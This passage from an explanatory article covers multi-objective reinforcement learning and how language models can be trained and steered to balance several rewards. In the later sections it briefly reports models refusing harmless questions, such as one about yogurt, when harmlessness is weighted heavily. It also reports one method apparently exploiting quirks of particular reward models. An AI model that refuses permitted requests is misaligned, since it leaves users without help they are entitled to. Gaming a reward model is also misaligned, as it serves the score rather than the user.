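| Test: [1, 1, −1] | 60 | 240 | −20 | 250 |

City A or City B was always best in training, but City C or City D was always best under the new prices. Someone who recalculated the value of every city would therefore switch to C or D, while someone who considered only the cities that had been best before would choose the better of A and B.

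Most participants' choices followed the second pattern. They chose A or B on 69% of test trials, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. On those trials, they picked the better of the two 93% of the time, so they weren't just repeating old choices out of habit. They earned an average of 147 per test trial. Random choices would have earned 77, always choosing the better of A and B 165, and perfect choices 180.

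This doesn't show that people can manage with a scalar reward, because participants saw the gem counts as well as the profit after each training choice. The third gem was worthless throughout training, so someone who saw only the profits could have worked out how many of the first two gems each city had, but not how many of the third. Every new set of prices gave the third gem a value of 1 or −1. A player with only the old profits would have been in the same position as an agent that had served Chester and was now asked to serve Louis.

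The brain scans partly supported the idea of policy reuse. The researchers trained a program to identify which of the four cities a participant's brain activity represented. During test trials, it detected the better of the two familiar cities slightly more often than the 25% expected by chance, at 28.1% in a visual region and 25.9% in a prefrontal region. Participants with a stronger signal in the visual region also reused the familiar choice more often.

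However, the researchers found no sign of the gem counts in the brain activity, although the algorithm needs them to work out each city's profit. Their method may not have been sensitive enough to detect the counts. Or some participants may have taken a shortcut, such as finding the gem with the highest price and choosing a city that had been good for that gem before. This shortcut would have produced the same choices as policy reuse in three of the four test tasks.

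Participants may also have been planning with an incomplete memory of the cities. The more often they reused old choices, the larger their errors tended to be when they later estimated the gem counts in the cities that had been poor choices in training. Each trial involved only one decision, so the experiment couldn't distinguish this kind of planning from the use of stored successor features. Participants also had little reason to reconsider all four cities, because the best one was worth only 10 or 20 points more than the better familiar one.

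## When does a multi-objective agent fail to adapt?

An agent with a vector reward can prepare only for changes in how much people value the things its designers chose to measure. Suppose the guinea pigs' maze gave rewards for hay and speed but not for carrot. An agent that had served Chester still couldn't choose reliably for Louis. The proof about scalar rewards applies to this agent too, because neither of its rewards depends on carrot.

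### Objectives that nobody measured

Hayes and colleagues describe a "review and adjust" cycle that allows for such omissions. The agent learns a set of policies. The user picks one after seeing what each would achieve, then reviews that choice before the agent starts work. If the user's priorities have changed, another policy from the set may suit them better. If something important is missing, the designers change the reward vector and the agent learns a new set. The engineers in the traffic example do this when they give pollution around schools its own entry.

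Separate values make part of the review easier. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that breaks a vase. If its owner asks why it didn't swerve, an agent with a single value can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. An agent with several values could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then judge whether the agent overestimated that risk or gave it too much weight. But a reviewer can't use separate values to notice a problem that none of them measures. The traffic engineers find the problem on a pollution map, which is more detailed than the pollution total in the reward.

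Adding the missing entry may not be enough, because the agent may have discarded the policy it now needs. In the maze, a convex coverage set contains only the policies for locations 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the designers add the vet's pesticide scores (0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9) as a third objective and give it half the total weight, with a quarter each for hay and carrot. Location 4 is now worth 0.725, while the best stored policy is worth 0.4. If hay and carrot have equal weights, location 4 is the best stash whenever the pesticide objective has more than about 7% of the total weight.

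The agent can reuse its knowledge of the dynamics, which is still correct. The designers can also add the safety scores to its old experience, but only if its records show which stash it visited on each run.

Some objectives, such as a passenger's comfort, are hard to write as a formula. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning the reward vector from comparisons instead. A teacher looks at two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one under a given weight vector. The program then fits a reward model with one output per objective. If the model gives the two stretches total rewards **R**₀ and **R**₁, a standard formula for the chance that the teacher prefers the second is

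P = 1 / (1 + e^(−**w** · (**R**₁ − **R**₀)))

Training adjusts the outputs until these chances fit the teacher's choices. If all the weight is on comfort, the comparison affects only the output for comfort. Mu and colleagues report that agents trained on the learned rewards did about as well on benchmark tasks as agents trained on the true rewards, and better in energy-management and highway-driving tasks. Since the other agents had the true rewards, the learned rewards may simply have been easier to learn from. The method requires a teacher who can judge behaviour under whatever weights the program specifies.

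### Needs that a weighted sum can't express

An agent that measures everything that matters may still have prepared for the wrong kind of utility function. Suppose the vet decides that an animal needs at least 0.65 of hay and, beyond that, as much carrot as possible. Its utility is the amount of carrot if it gets enough hay, and 0 otherwise. Locations 2 and 3 don't have enough hay, and location 1 has no carrot. The best single stash is therefore location 4, which has a utility of 0.4 but isn't in the convex coverage set.

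The animal could also go to location 1 on one run in eight and to location 3 on the other seven. Its average meal would be

1/8 × [1, 0] + 7/8 × [0.6, 0.6] = [0.65, 0.525]

This average meets the need for hay and contains more carrot than location 4. Whether it is better depends on whether the vet applies the rule to the average or to each run, the same choice that separated the commuter's two employers. If **G** is the return vector from one run and u is the utility function, the two criteria are:

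| Criterion | Formula | Location 4 every time | Mixture of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalarised expected returns (SER): utility of the average | u(E[**G**]) | 0.4 | 0.525 |
| Expected scalarised returns (ESR): average utility of the runs | E[u(**G**)] | 0.4 | 0 |

The mixture scores 0 when every run must meet the need, because seven runs in eight provide too little hay and the rest provide no carrot. Hayes and colleagues recommend ESR for decisions such as medical treatment, where a patient may have only one chance and gains nothing from a good average across other patients. SER suits a policy that someone will use many times, when only the long-run average matters.

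The choice of criterion affects whether the policies in a convex coverage set are enough. Hayes and colleagues note that under SER, mixtures of those policies can reproduce the best trade-offs for any utility function that rises with each objective. Under ESR, choosing at random between policies at the start of each run can't do better than always using the best one, because the mixture's expected utility is the average of the policies' expected utilities.

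Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, add a third approach, applying the utility function at every step and summing the results. This suits a car that may hit obstacles, because the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of a collision, and many light bumps don't add up to one serious crash. They argue that a single problem may need all three approaches. In their example, a manager assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances. Large daily doses do immediate harm, while smaller doses can do harm by building up over a month or longer.

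In Mertens and colleagues' model, ignoring random variation, the most skilled worker receives a dose of 17.5 on each day spent on the most toxic task, or 525 over 30 days. Each worker's utility drops most steeply around a daily dose of 25 and a monthly dose of 400, so this worker's daily dose is acceptable but the monthly total isn't. A colleague who took over the task for some days would receive 28 or 56 in a single day. Mertens and colleagues report that optimising for different timescales leads to different policies, and that considering all the timescales together leads to yet another.

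Successor features can handle the daily limit if the designer adds the daily harm as an extra feature. They can't in general express SER or ESR with a nonlinear utility function, because the agent can only take a weighted sum of the accumulated features. Bagatella and colleagues' extension of the forward-backward method to general utilities is a partial exception, since it searches for a policy whose expected visits to each state score well.

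### Keeping more policies, or alternating between them

Pareto-based methods discard fewer policies, so they cover a wider range of utility functions. They drop a policy only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of the four stashes in the maze is dropped under this rule, so the agent keeps location 4 and can use it as soon as the vet announces the new rule. Under SER, the full set of undropped policies contains a best policy for any utility function that never falls when an objective improves.

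However, this set can be far larger than a convex coverage set, and many of its policies may be useless. Hayes and colleagues therefore advise designers to narrow the search using whatever they know about the user's utility function. They also wrote in 2021 that the right set of policies for ESR was an open question.

Some of the policies must also depend on earlier rewards. Suppose the animal that chooses between hay and carrot in each of two rooms must eat hay at least once. In room 2 it should take carrot if it ate hay in room 1 and hay otherwise. The agent's state must therefore include the food eaten so far, which makes the state space larger and learning slower.

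Steering methods avoid some of this work when only the average matters. They switch between stored policies to move the average return towards a target. In the maze, the agent could go to location 1 whenever the average amount of hay so far is below 0.65, and to location 3 otherwise. After its first visit to location 1, it would go to location 3 eight times before the average fell below the target. In the long run, it would visit location 1 on one run in eight. The average return would approach [0.65, 0.525] without random choices, using two policies already in the convex coverage set.

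Hayes and colleagues warn that some mixtures are unacceptable no matter how good their average result is. A reservoir operator can't justify draining the reservoir and flooding a town on a few days by pointing to good results on the rest. Steering also needs many runs, so it can't help a patient who will have the treatment only once.

### When luck interferes with the choice

Random events cause another problem when the user wants one fixed policy with a good average result. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates it with a small problem called Space Traders. A ship carries goods to another planet and returns with the payment. For each leg it can fly directly, take a slower but safe indirect route, or teleport, which takes no time but is the riskiest option. The user wants at least an 88% chance of completing the mission and, subject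 to that, the shortest average time. These are six of the nine possible policies:

| Way out | Way back | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22.0 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.6 |
| Teleport | Teleport | 72% | 0 |

The best single policy is to fly out directly and return by the indirect route. In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) trained a multi-objective Q-learning agent on this problem 20 times, for 20,000 voyages each. The agent settled on the best policy in one run. In 13 others, it chose the indirect route out and the direct route back, which is just as safe but takes 5.4 time units longer on average.

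The agent makes this mistake because it decides at the second planet using only what can happen from there. Flying home directly succeeds 90% of the time, which is above the 88% threshold, and is faster than the indirect route, so the agent always plans to return directly. But when it also flies out directly, one voyage in ten fails before reaching the second planet, and the total chance of success falls to 81%. The agent would choose the safer, indirect route home only if it counted the voyages that failed on the way out. Since it doesn't, it makes the outward journey safer instead.

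Noise makes the results worse. The agent's estimates shift after every voyage, and a threshold can turn a tiny error into a completely different choice. In one run, a few lucky successes made flying directly both ways look safe enough, although its true success rate was 81%. With a weighted sum, a small error can only lead the agent to a policy that is nearly as good as the best one.

The researchers tried each of three remedies with both a constant learning rate and one that gradually fell to zero, so that later voyages changed the estimates less. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended with the best policy.

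| Method | Constant rate | Falling rate | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1 | 0 | Settled on the same wrong policy in all 20 runs with a falling rate |
| Penalty for every failed voyage | 10 | 20 | 0 of 20 when the direct route out had an extra stop |
| Statistics covering all voyages | 15 | 20 | 0 of 20 when the travel times for the two legs were swapped |
| Choosing the whole voyage in advance | 14 | 20 | Too many policies in larger problems |

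The penalty helped because the agent's running total at the second planet then reflected the risk of the outward journey. The extra stop separated the choice of route from the failure, so the total no longer reflected that risk. The method that kept statistics on all voyages failed in the altered problem because it included the agent's exploratory trips, which made the second planet seem harder to reach than it was under the agent's intended policy. Choosing the whole voyage in advance removes the need to decide from local information, but with three actions and 20 states, the agent would have about 3.5 billion policies to compare.

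Requiring one fixed policy causes part of the difficulty. No weighted sum of safety and speed makes flying out directly and returning indirectly the best choice, as with location 4 in the maze. If only the long-run average matters, the agent can do better by taking the indirect route both ways on one voyage in five, and teleporting out and returning indirectly on the other four. This gives an 88% success rate and an average time of 11.2. An ordinary agent can learn each of these two policies, because each is best for some weighted sum, and a steering rule can alternate between them. This mix would not suit a user who wants at least an 88% chance of success on every voyage, because four in five voyages would have only an 85% chance.

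Ding and colleagues suggest two directions for further work. Methods that adjust the whole policy directly don't make a separate decision at each planet, but they usually produce policies that make some choices at random. Distributional methods learn the full range of possible returns instead of only the average, which might help with both the noise and the missing voyages. The experiments used tables, and the researchers expect the problems to be worse with neural networks, whose approximations add further errors. These problems don't affect the argument for weighted sums, where deciding from the values at each state is enough.

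### Working out what the user now wants

An agent may have the right policy in store and still not know that it should use it. Comparing two known outcomes is an easy way for a user to supply this information. If someone prefers a policy with value **V** to one with value **V**′, their weights must satisfy

**w** · (**V** − **V**′) > 0

In the maze, an animal that prefers location 1 to location 3 has a weight on hay above 0.6, and one that prefers location 2 to location 3 has a weight below 0.4. Two questions are therefore enough to find any animal's best stash, though not its exact weights. Watching an expert's choices narrows the range of possible weights in the same way, as Barrett and Narayanan suggested, provided the expert chooses well. With more objectives and many similar policies, the agent would need more questions. For utility functions that aren't weighted sums, Hayes and colleagues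 describe a method that fits a flexible statistical model to users' answers and assumes that improving an objective never makes anyone worse off.

If users only give a score after the agent has acted, the agent has to choose actions that help it learn the weights. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, adapt a method from bandit problems, in which a gambler must balance playing the best-known slot machine against trying others. At every step, their agent estimates the task code **ẑ** from the rewards so far and picks the code **z** with the highest value of

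**ψ**(s, **z**) · **ẑ** + √β × uncertainty of **ψ**(s, **z**)

The product on the left is the return estimated from the successor features of the policy for **z**. The other term is large for policies that would collect features the agent knows little about, and β controls how much the agent explores.

This would get the agent out of the trap at location 3. After ten meals of [0.6, 0.6], the agent has a good estimate of how much an animal likes hay and carrot together, but no evidence about which the animal prefers. With the method's regularising constant set to 1, the uncertainty is about 0.3 for another visit to location 3 and 0.75 for a visit to location 1 or 2. If β is large enough, the agent will try one of those stashes. But the calculation assumes that all the rewards come from the same task. If an animal's tastes change without warning, the old rewards will distort the estimate until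 the agent detects the change and starts again.

Bagot and colleagues tested the idea on a 9-by-9 grid as a proof of concept. Searching for the best code by gradient descent gave unstable results, so they tried random codes and kept the most promising. OptiBFM, the method from the ColorGrid comparison, is based on similar reasoning.

An agent can choose badly even with a complete set of scores, because it has to turn them into a task code. It usually picks the code whose predicted rewards have the smallest total squared error. If most states have low rewards, this code may be accurate for them but inaccurate for the few high-reward states, which matter most. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this code and adjusts it to separate the predicted rewards of high-scoring and low-scoring states, while keeping it close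 to the original.

The adjustment improved results on 18 of 20 locomotion tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks that give rewards in most states. With forward-backward representations, it raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 77.5% to 88.8% in one maze but lowered it from 51.5% to 45.7% in another. Tu and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most the largest error in the predicted rewards multiplied by how much the chosen policy and the best policy differ in where they go. A poor reward estimate therefore causes no loss if the chosen policy goes to the same places as the best one.

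A better fit can't make up for a missing feature, though. If the agent records only hay and carrot, no task code can make location 4 look safest, because its point lies inside the triangle formed by the points for the other three stashes.

In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) try to infer changing priorities without asking anyone. Their main example is an agent queuing for food, which must balance fairness against its need for energy. A network takes the agent's recent states, including its energy and the time left, and estimates a probability for each possible weighting of its objectives. The agent samples several weightings, picks the one with the highest predicted utility and acts on it. As the deadline approaches, the weight on energy rises and the agent may jump the queue.

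Cao and colleagues report that their agent performed better after a change than one with fixed weights, in the queue, a maze and some robot-control tasks. This approach makes sense when the situation determines the right priorities, as hunger does for the squirrel, but it isn't a way to discover a user's wishes. The training favours weights that make the agent's returns look large, and it discourages putting weight on objectives the agent can't currently achieve. In the guinea pigs' maze, weights of [1, 0] would yield a reward of 1, while Louis's true weights would yield only 0.6. Other terms in the training limit this bias, but the agent can't infer an animal's tastes from reward vectors alone.

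### When the surroundings change too

Value vectors also become unreliable when the dynamics change, for example when the experimenter blocks the corridor to location 3. An agent with a scalar reward has the same problem, but an agent with a vector reward has more to correct because it may have stored many policies that used that corridor.

Teoh and colleagues tested eight multi-objective algorithms in six simulated domains. They changed the environment after every training run, for example by altering friction or the layout of a grid. The agents couldn't observe these settings directly. After training, the agents were tested in a range of environments. A score of 1 means an agent covers the trade-offs between objectives as well as the best known policies for each environment. The table gives the best algorithm's score in each domain, averaged over the middle half of its results.

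| Domain | Best score |
|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.66 |
| One-legged hopping robot | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.41 |
| Grid with lava | 0.37 |
| Running cheetah robot | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.07 |

In one lava grid, an agent trained on that grid alone took efficient routes, while the agent trained on many grids wandered over the goals almost at random. In Super Mario Bros., the agents scored close to zero on a stage left out of training, even though it looked similar to stages they had trained on. The scores measure hypervolume, which can be high even when an agent fails to follow its weights, but values this low mean that the agents had few good policies under any weights.

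The researchers also compared the agents with SAC, an algorithm trained on a fixed scalar reward for the hopping robot. Several multi-objective agents scored higher on that reward than SAC. On a slippery floor, for example, the best behaviour came from weights that favoured an upright posture as well as speed, while SAC had learned one way of moving for every floor. But for each floor, the researchers tried policies from across the agent's range and reported the best. SAC got the same number of attempts, but they varied much less. The comparison shows that a varied set of policies can contain a good one for unfamiliar conditions, but the agent or its user would still have to find it.

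Heating and cooling a building poses a similar problem, because a company may want to use one controller in many buildings whose occupants weigh comfort against cost differently. *BEAVER* (Liu, Umenberger and Chen, 2025) trained an agent on one simulated building and tested it with five levels of wall insulation. Its hypervolume (in tens of millions) was between 9.27 and 9.76 at four of the levels and 8.49 at the other. Training on a mixture of insulation levels raised the lowest score only to 8.59.

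Climate had a larger effect. An agent trained in a warm marine climate had an average utility of 9.67 thousand there, 9.58 thousand in a hot, humid climate, and between 8.71 and 9.25 thousand in the other four. Some of the loss may come from the climates themselves, since even an agent trained in a harsher climate might use more energy or keep people less comfortable. Liu and colleagues don't compare these scores with those of agents trained separately in each climate, which is the kind of comparison Teoh and colleagues make for their environments. The percentage differences are also hard to interpret because the reward formula adds a constant at every step, and a larger constant would make the same loss a smaller percentage.

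## Does the argument apply to language models?

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of one. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The dynamics are trivial because each chosen token is added to the end of the text. They don't change while the model writes a single response, as they would for an agent that met a blocked corridor or a slippery floor. But what people want from a response varies all the time, and developers often train these models on one score per response.

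### How several qualities become one score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A program then fits a reward model to these choices, much as Mu and colleagues' method does, but the model gives response y to prompt x a single score r(x, y) instead of a vector. Developers then adjust the language model to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

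Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y in response to x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability before this stage of training. The second term penalizes drift from the earlier model, and β sets the penalty's strength.

He, Yang and colleagues point out in *One Model for All* (2026) that this procedure commits the model to a single average preference chosen by its developers. Even when developers have separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, they usually combine the scores in a weighted sum, according to *Preference Orchestrator* (2025). With equal weights, a response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness gets 0.6, and so does one with the two scores reversed.

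If people give only an overall verdict, they weigh the objectives in their heads. Sometimes they can't decide, for example because one option is faster and the other is safer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that researchers commonly discard such cases, although these cases show where the objectives conflict. Their method lets people answer "incomparable" and fits a reward vector to the answers. In their model, people are more likely to give this answer when the difference between the two options varies more across objectives. This makes the fitting problem harder. They prove that no model with the properties they want has a convex loss, so training could settle on a fit that isn't the best one.

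The desired trade-off can change after training. A different user may want more jokes and less detail, or the developer may decide that the model refuses too many requests. New weights on the existing scores can describe both changes. But a new policy on medical advice may need a score that nobody has recorded, as pesticide did in the maze.

### Averaging separately trained models

Developers can keep the trade-off open by training one model for each reward and averaging the models' parameters:

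θ(**w**) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

Here θ₁ denotes all the parameters of the model trained on the first reward. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues introduced this method in *Rewarded soups* (2023). It relies on all the models starting from the same pretrained model, because averaging the parameters of such models tends to produce a model that also works well. Serving a new user then requires some arithmetic on the parameters but no further training.

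However, the averaged model gets no training on the trade-off it is supposed to make. In the maze, this would mean training one network for Chester and one for Milo, then hoping that their average goes to location 3 for Louis. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen et al., 2024) shows that the best policy for a mixture of rewards may not be any of the averages.

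### Combining the models' predictions

Shi and colleagues combine the models' predictions instead of their parameters. At each step, every model gives a probability for each possible next token s, and the program picks

next token = argmax over s of π₁(s)^w₁ × π₂(s)^w₂ × …

The reason for multiplying comes from the penalty for drifting. With that penalty, the best policy for a reward r is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

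The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A model trained this way gives one response the highest probability, but its probabilities also show how good every other response is. Suppose the original model chose each stash in the maze equally often and β is 0.5. The table shows how often the models for Chester and Milo would choose each stash, and two ways of combining those models for Louis.

| Location | Chester's model | Milo's model | Average of the two | Product, rescaled to 100% |
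|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 7% | 27% | 23% |
| 2 | 6% | 53% | 30% | 23% |
| 3 | 21% | 24% | 22% | 28% |
| 4 | 26% | 16% | 21% | 26% |

Averaging the probabilities makes location 2 the most likely choice. Multiplying them makes location 3, Louis's best stash, the most likely, although neither model gives it the highest probability. The calculation is exact for complete responses, but a language model generates one token at a time, so in practice the result is approximate.

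The same formula shows what a developer can do with only one model trained on one combined score. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) describes a way to change how strongly the reward affects a trained model, without retraining, by comparing that model with the original. In effect, this multiplies r by a number the developer chooses. A model trained for Louis could be made to choose location 3 more often or to go back to choosing at random, but no setting would turn it into a model for Chester, because the hay and carrot have been combined into one score.

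Shi and colleagues tested their method on three 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, one trained for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for humour. With equal weights, combining the models' predictions earned 12.8% more reward than averaging their parameters. For trade-offs between harmlessness and humour, combining predictions did worse than training a new model for each trade-off, although that training takes much more computation. Combining predictions also requires running every model for every token.

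### Writing the weights into the prompt

The third approach trains one model that receives the weights as an input, like the conditioned networks in control tasks. For a language model, the input can be a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The training objective is

maximise E[ **w** · **r**(x, y) ], with **w** drawn from a distribution p and y from π(y|x, **w**)

Two early systems, SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024), put target scores in the prompt instead of weights and learned by imitating examples.

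The choice of p matters because a good average can hide poor results for some users. Suppose 10% of the weightings are hard to satisfy. A change that gains 0.1 of utility on the other 90% and loses 0.1 on the hard ones raises the average by 0.08, so training will favour it. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) found that the hard weightings differ between pairs of objectives. Of three fixed distributions, the one concentrated on balanced weights was best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. The paper's method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting p towards the weightings on which the model currently performs worst.

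They compared it with other methods on BeaverTails, a data set with many harmful requests, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and five random seeds. The table gives the results for harmlessness and helpfulness. The third column gives each method's average utility at the tested weighting where it performed worst.

| Method | Hypervolume | Utility at worst-served weights | Training time (GPU hours) |
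|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.790 | 0.293 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups (averages models trained on mixed rewards) | 9.475 | 0.407 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.603 | 0.024 | 20.12 |
| Panacea (builds the weights into the network, fixed p) | 7.717 | 0.315 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.590 | 0.760 | 8.95 |

Training a separate model for each of the eleven weightings took 101.94 GPU hours. These results favour training on many trade-offs over combining specialist models afterwards. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers had to write their own version of Panacea and left one step out of Bone Soups. MAESTRO's advantage also nearly disappeared on a summarising task, where its hypervolume was 1.478, compared with 1.470 for Bone Soups. The two reward models for that task ranked responses almost independently, so there was little trade-off to control.

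How much the objectives conflict may also depend on the training questions. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) describes rewriting questions so that each calls for several qualities. This raised the overall reward by an average of 4.6% when the model trained on all the objectives together.

### How closely do the responses follow the weights?

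He and colleagues also trained a Llama model with the weights in its prompt. Their method adds a penalty when the average rewards are too far from the requested weights. To test how well the weights controlled the responses, they used Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which is 1 when the responses change in exactly the same order as the weights.

| Method | Tau, humour and helpfulness | Tau, harmlessness and helpfulness |
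|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Rewarded soups | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| A separate model for each weighting (five weightings) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model also worked at weightings between those it had trained on, with no obvious loss of quality. But tau measures only the order of the changes, so a model can get a perfect score even if it changes very little. Rewarded soups had a tau of 1.00 for humour and helpfulness but a hypervolume of 6.1, compared with 14.2 for He and colleagues' model.

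Lee, Cho and Park asked their model which animals people can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed animals. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it added advice about licences and local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. The effect can be subtle on less sensitive questions. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), raising the weight on harmlessness from 0.5 to 0.8 made some personal advice more cautious in tone without changing the advice itself.

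A model can follow its reward weights and still do the wrong thing if the scores are poor measures. On another data set, the models in Lee, Cho and Park's comparison refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, when harmlessness had a high weight. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, but one held out of training gave them low scores. On BeaverTails, where refusing is often correct, MAESTRO stayed ahead under the held-out reward models, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the other methods, apparently because it had learned the quirks of particular reward models.

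### Changing the aim with an instruction

Developers may not need any of these methods, because people can tell a language model what they want. The prompt is part of the model's state, so an instruction can have the same effect as adding the reward weights to the state. If the model was trained on many tasks described in words, and scored on how well each response suited its prompt, then an instruction like "explain this to a child" puts it in a new state without changing the reward.

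Instructions can have large effects on models' answers. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports how much the answers changed when instructions favoured either individual rights or government authority. On a scale where 0 means no change and a value near 4 means a very large change, the average in English was 3.10. Gemma 3 27B changed the most, although its usual answers were among the least supportive of limiting rights. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the least. However, the test pushed models towards opposite positions, which is easier than getting them to strike a precise balance.

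Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested finer control. They asked models to rewrite texts, for example to make them slightly longer and much less formal. Fixed formulas rated reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If **z*** is the list of requested ratings and **ẑ** is the list the model achieved, the error is the distance between them:

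error = ‖**z*** − **ẑ**‖

Over 2,048 requests, Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.452, whereas choosing the ratings at random would give 0.770. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, but they also made changes nobody had requested. When asked for harder texts with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 tended to make them more formal too. Its median error was 0.404 when a request raised or lowered difficulty and formality together, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions.

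More detailed prompts did little to prevent these side effects. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one helped, so the models could produce better rewrites, but they rarely did. Doubling the number of attempts never cut the median error by more than 0.031.

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with the error as a penalty, using only difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but side effects, measured as a share of the total change, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160. This was partly because the untrained model had copied the original text in 13% of cases, which produces no side effects. Training nearly closed the gap in side effects between the two kinds of request, but mainly because side effects rose for the easier kind.

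These failures don't show that training on a single score is the cause. Difficult texts are often formal, so a model could learn to link difficulty with formality from ordinary text. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) gives more direct evidence that later training can make a model less flexible. It compares Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions. After this training, the models were generally worse at adapting their behaviour to examples in the prompt, though they could still use examples to perform ordinary tasks. Training to follow instructions usually involves imitation as well as rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

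### What the model can learn from elsewhere

Suppose a developer trained a model on a score that weighted helpfulness and harmlessness equally, and now wants to weight them 80 to 20. If the model had only its old scores and the new weights, the proof about Chester and Louis would apply, because the components can't be recovered from the combined score. This part of Vamplew and colleagues' argument therefore holds for language models.

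The conclusion that the agent has no basis for adapting doesn't follow for a language model. Helpfulness and harmlessness are properties of text, and the model has learned about text from far more than its reward, so it is like an agent that can see the carrot. If the developer writes "give more detail, and refuse only dangerous requests", the model can draw on what it knows about detail, refusals and danger, even though none of its scores measured them separately.

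Lee, Cho and Park found some evidence that the words in the prompt matter. When they removed the descriptions of the objectives and left only the percentages and names, the model covered a narrower range of trade-offs. In another test, they changed only the prompt to ask a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness to balance humour and helpfulness. Although its training had never rewarded humour, the model covered most of the range that a model trained for that pair could reach.

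Before this training, the same prompts had much less effect on the model, and its responses covered a range four to five times smaller. Practice with changing weights therefore seems to teach a model to follow weights in general, much as meta-learning teaches an agent to recognise new tasks. But the starting model had learned only by imitation, so a fairer comparison would be with a model trained on a fixed mixture of the two rewards. That would show how much flexibility a model loses by training on a single score.
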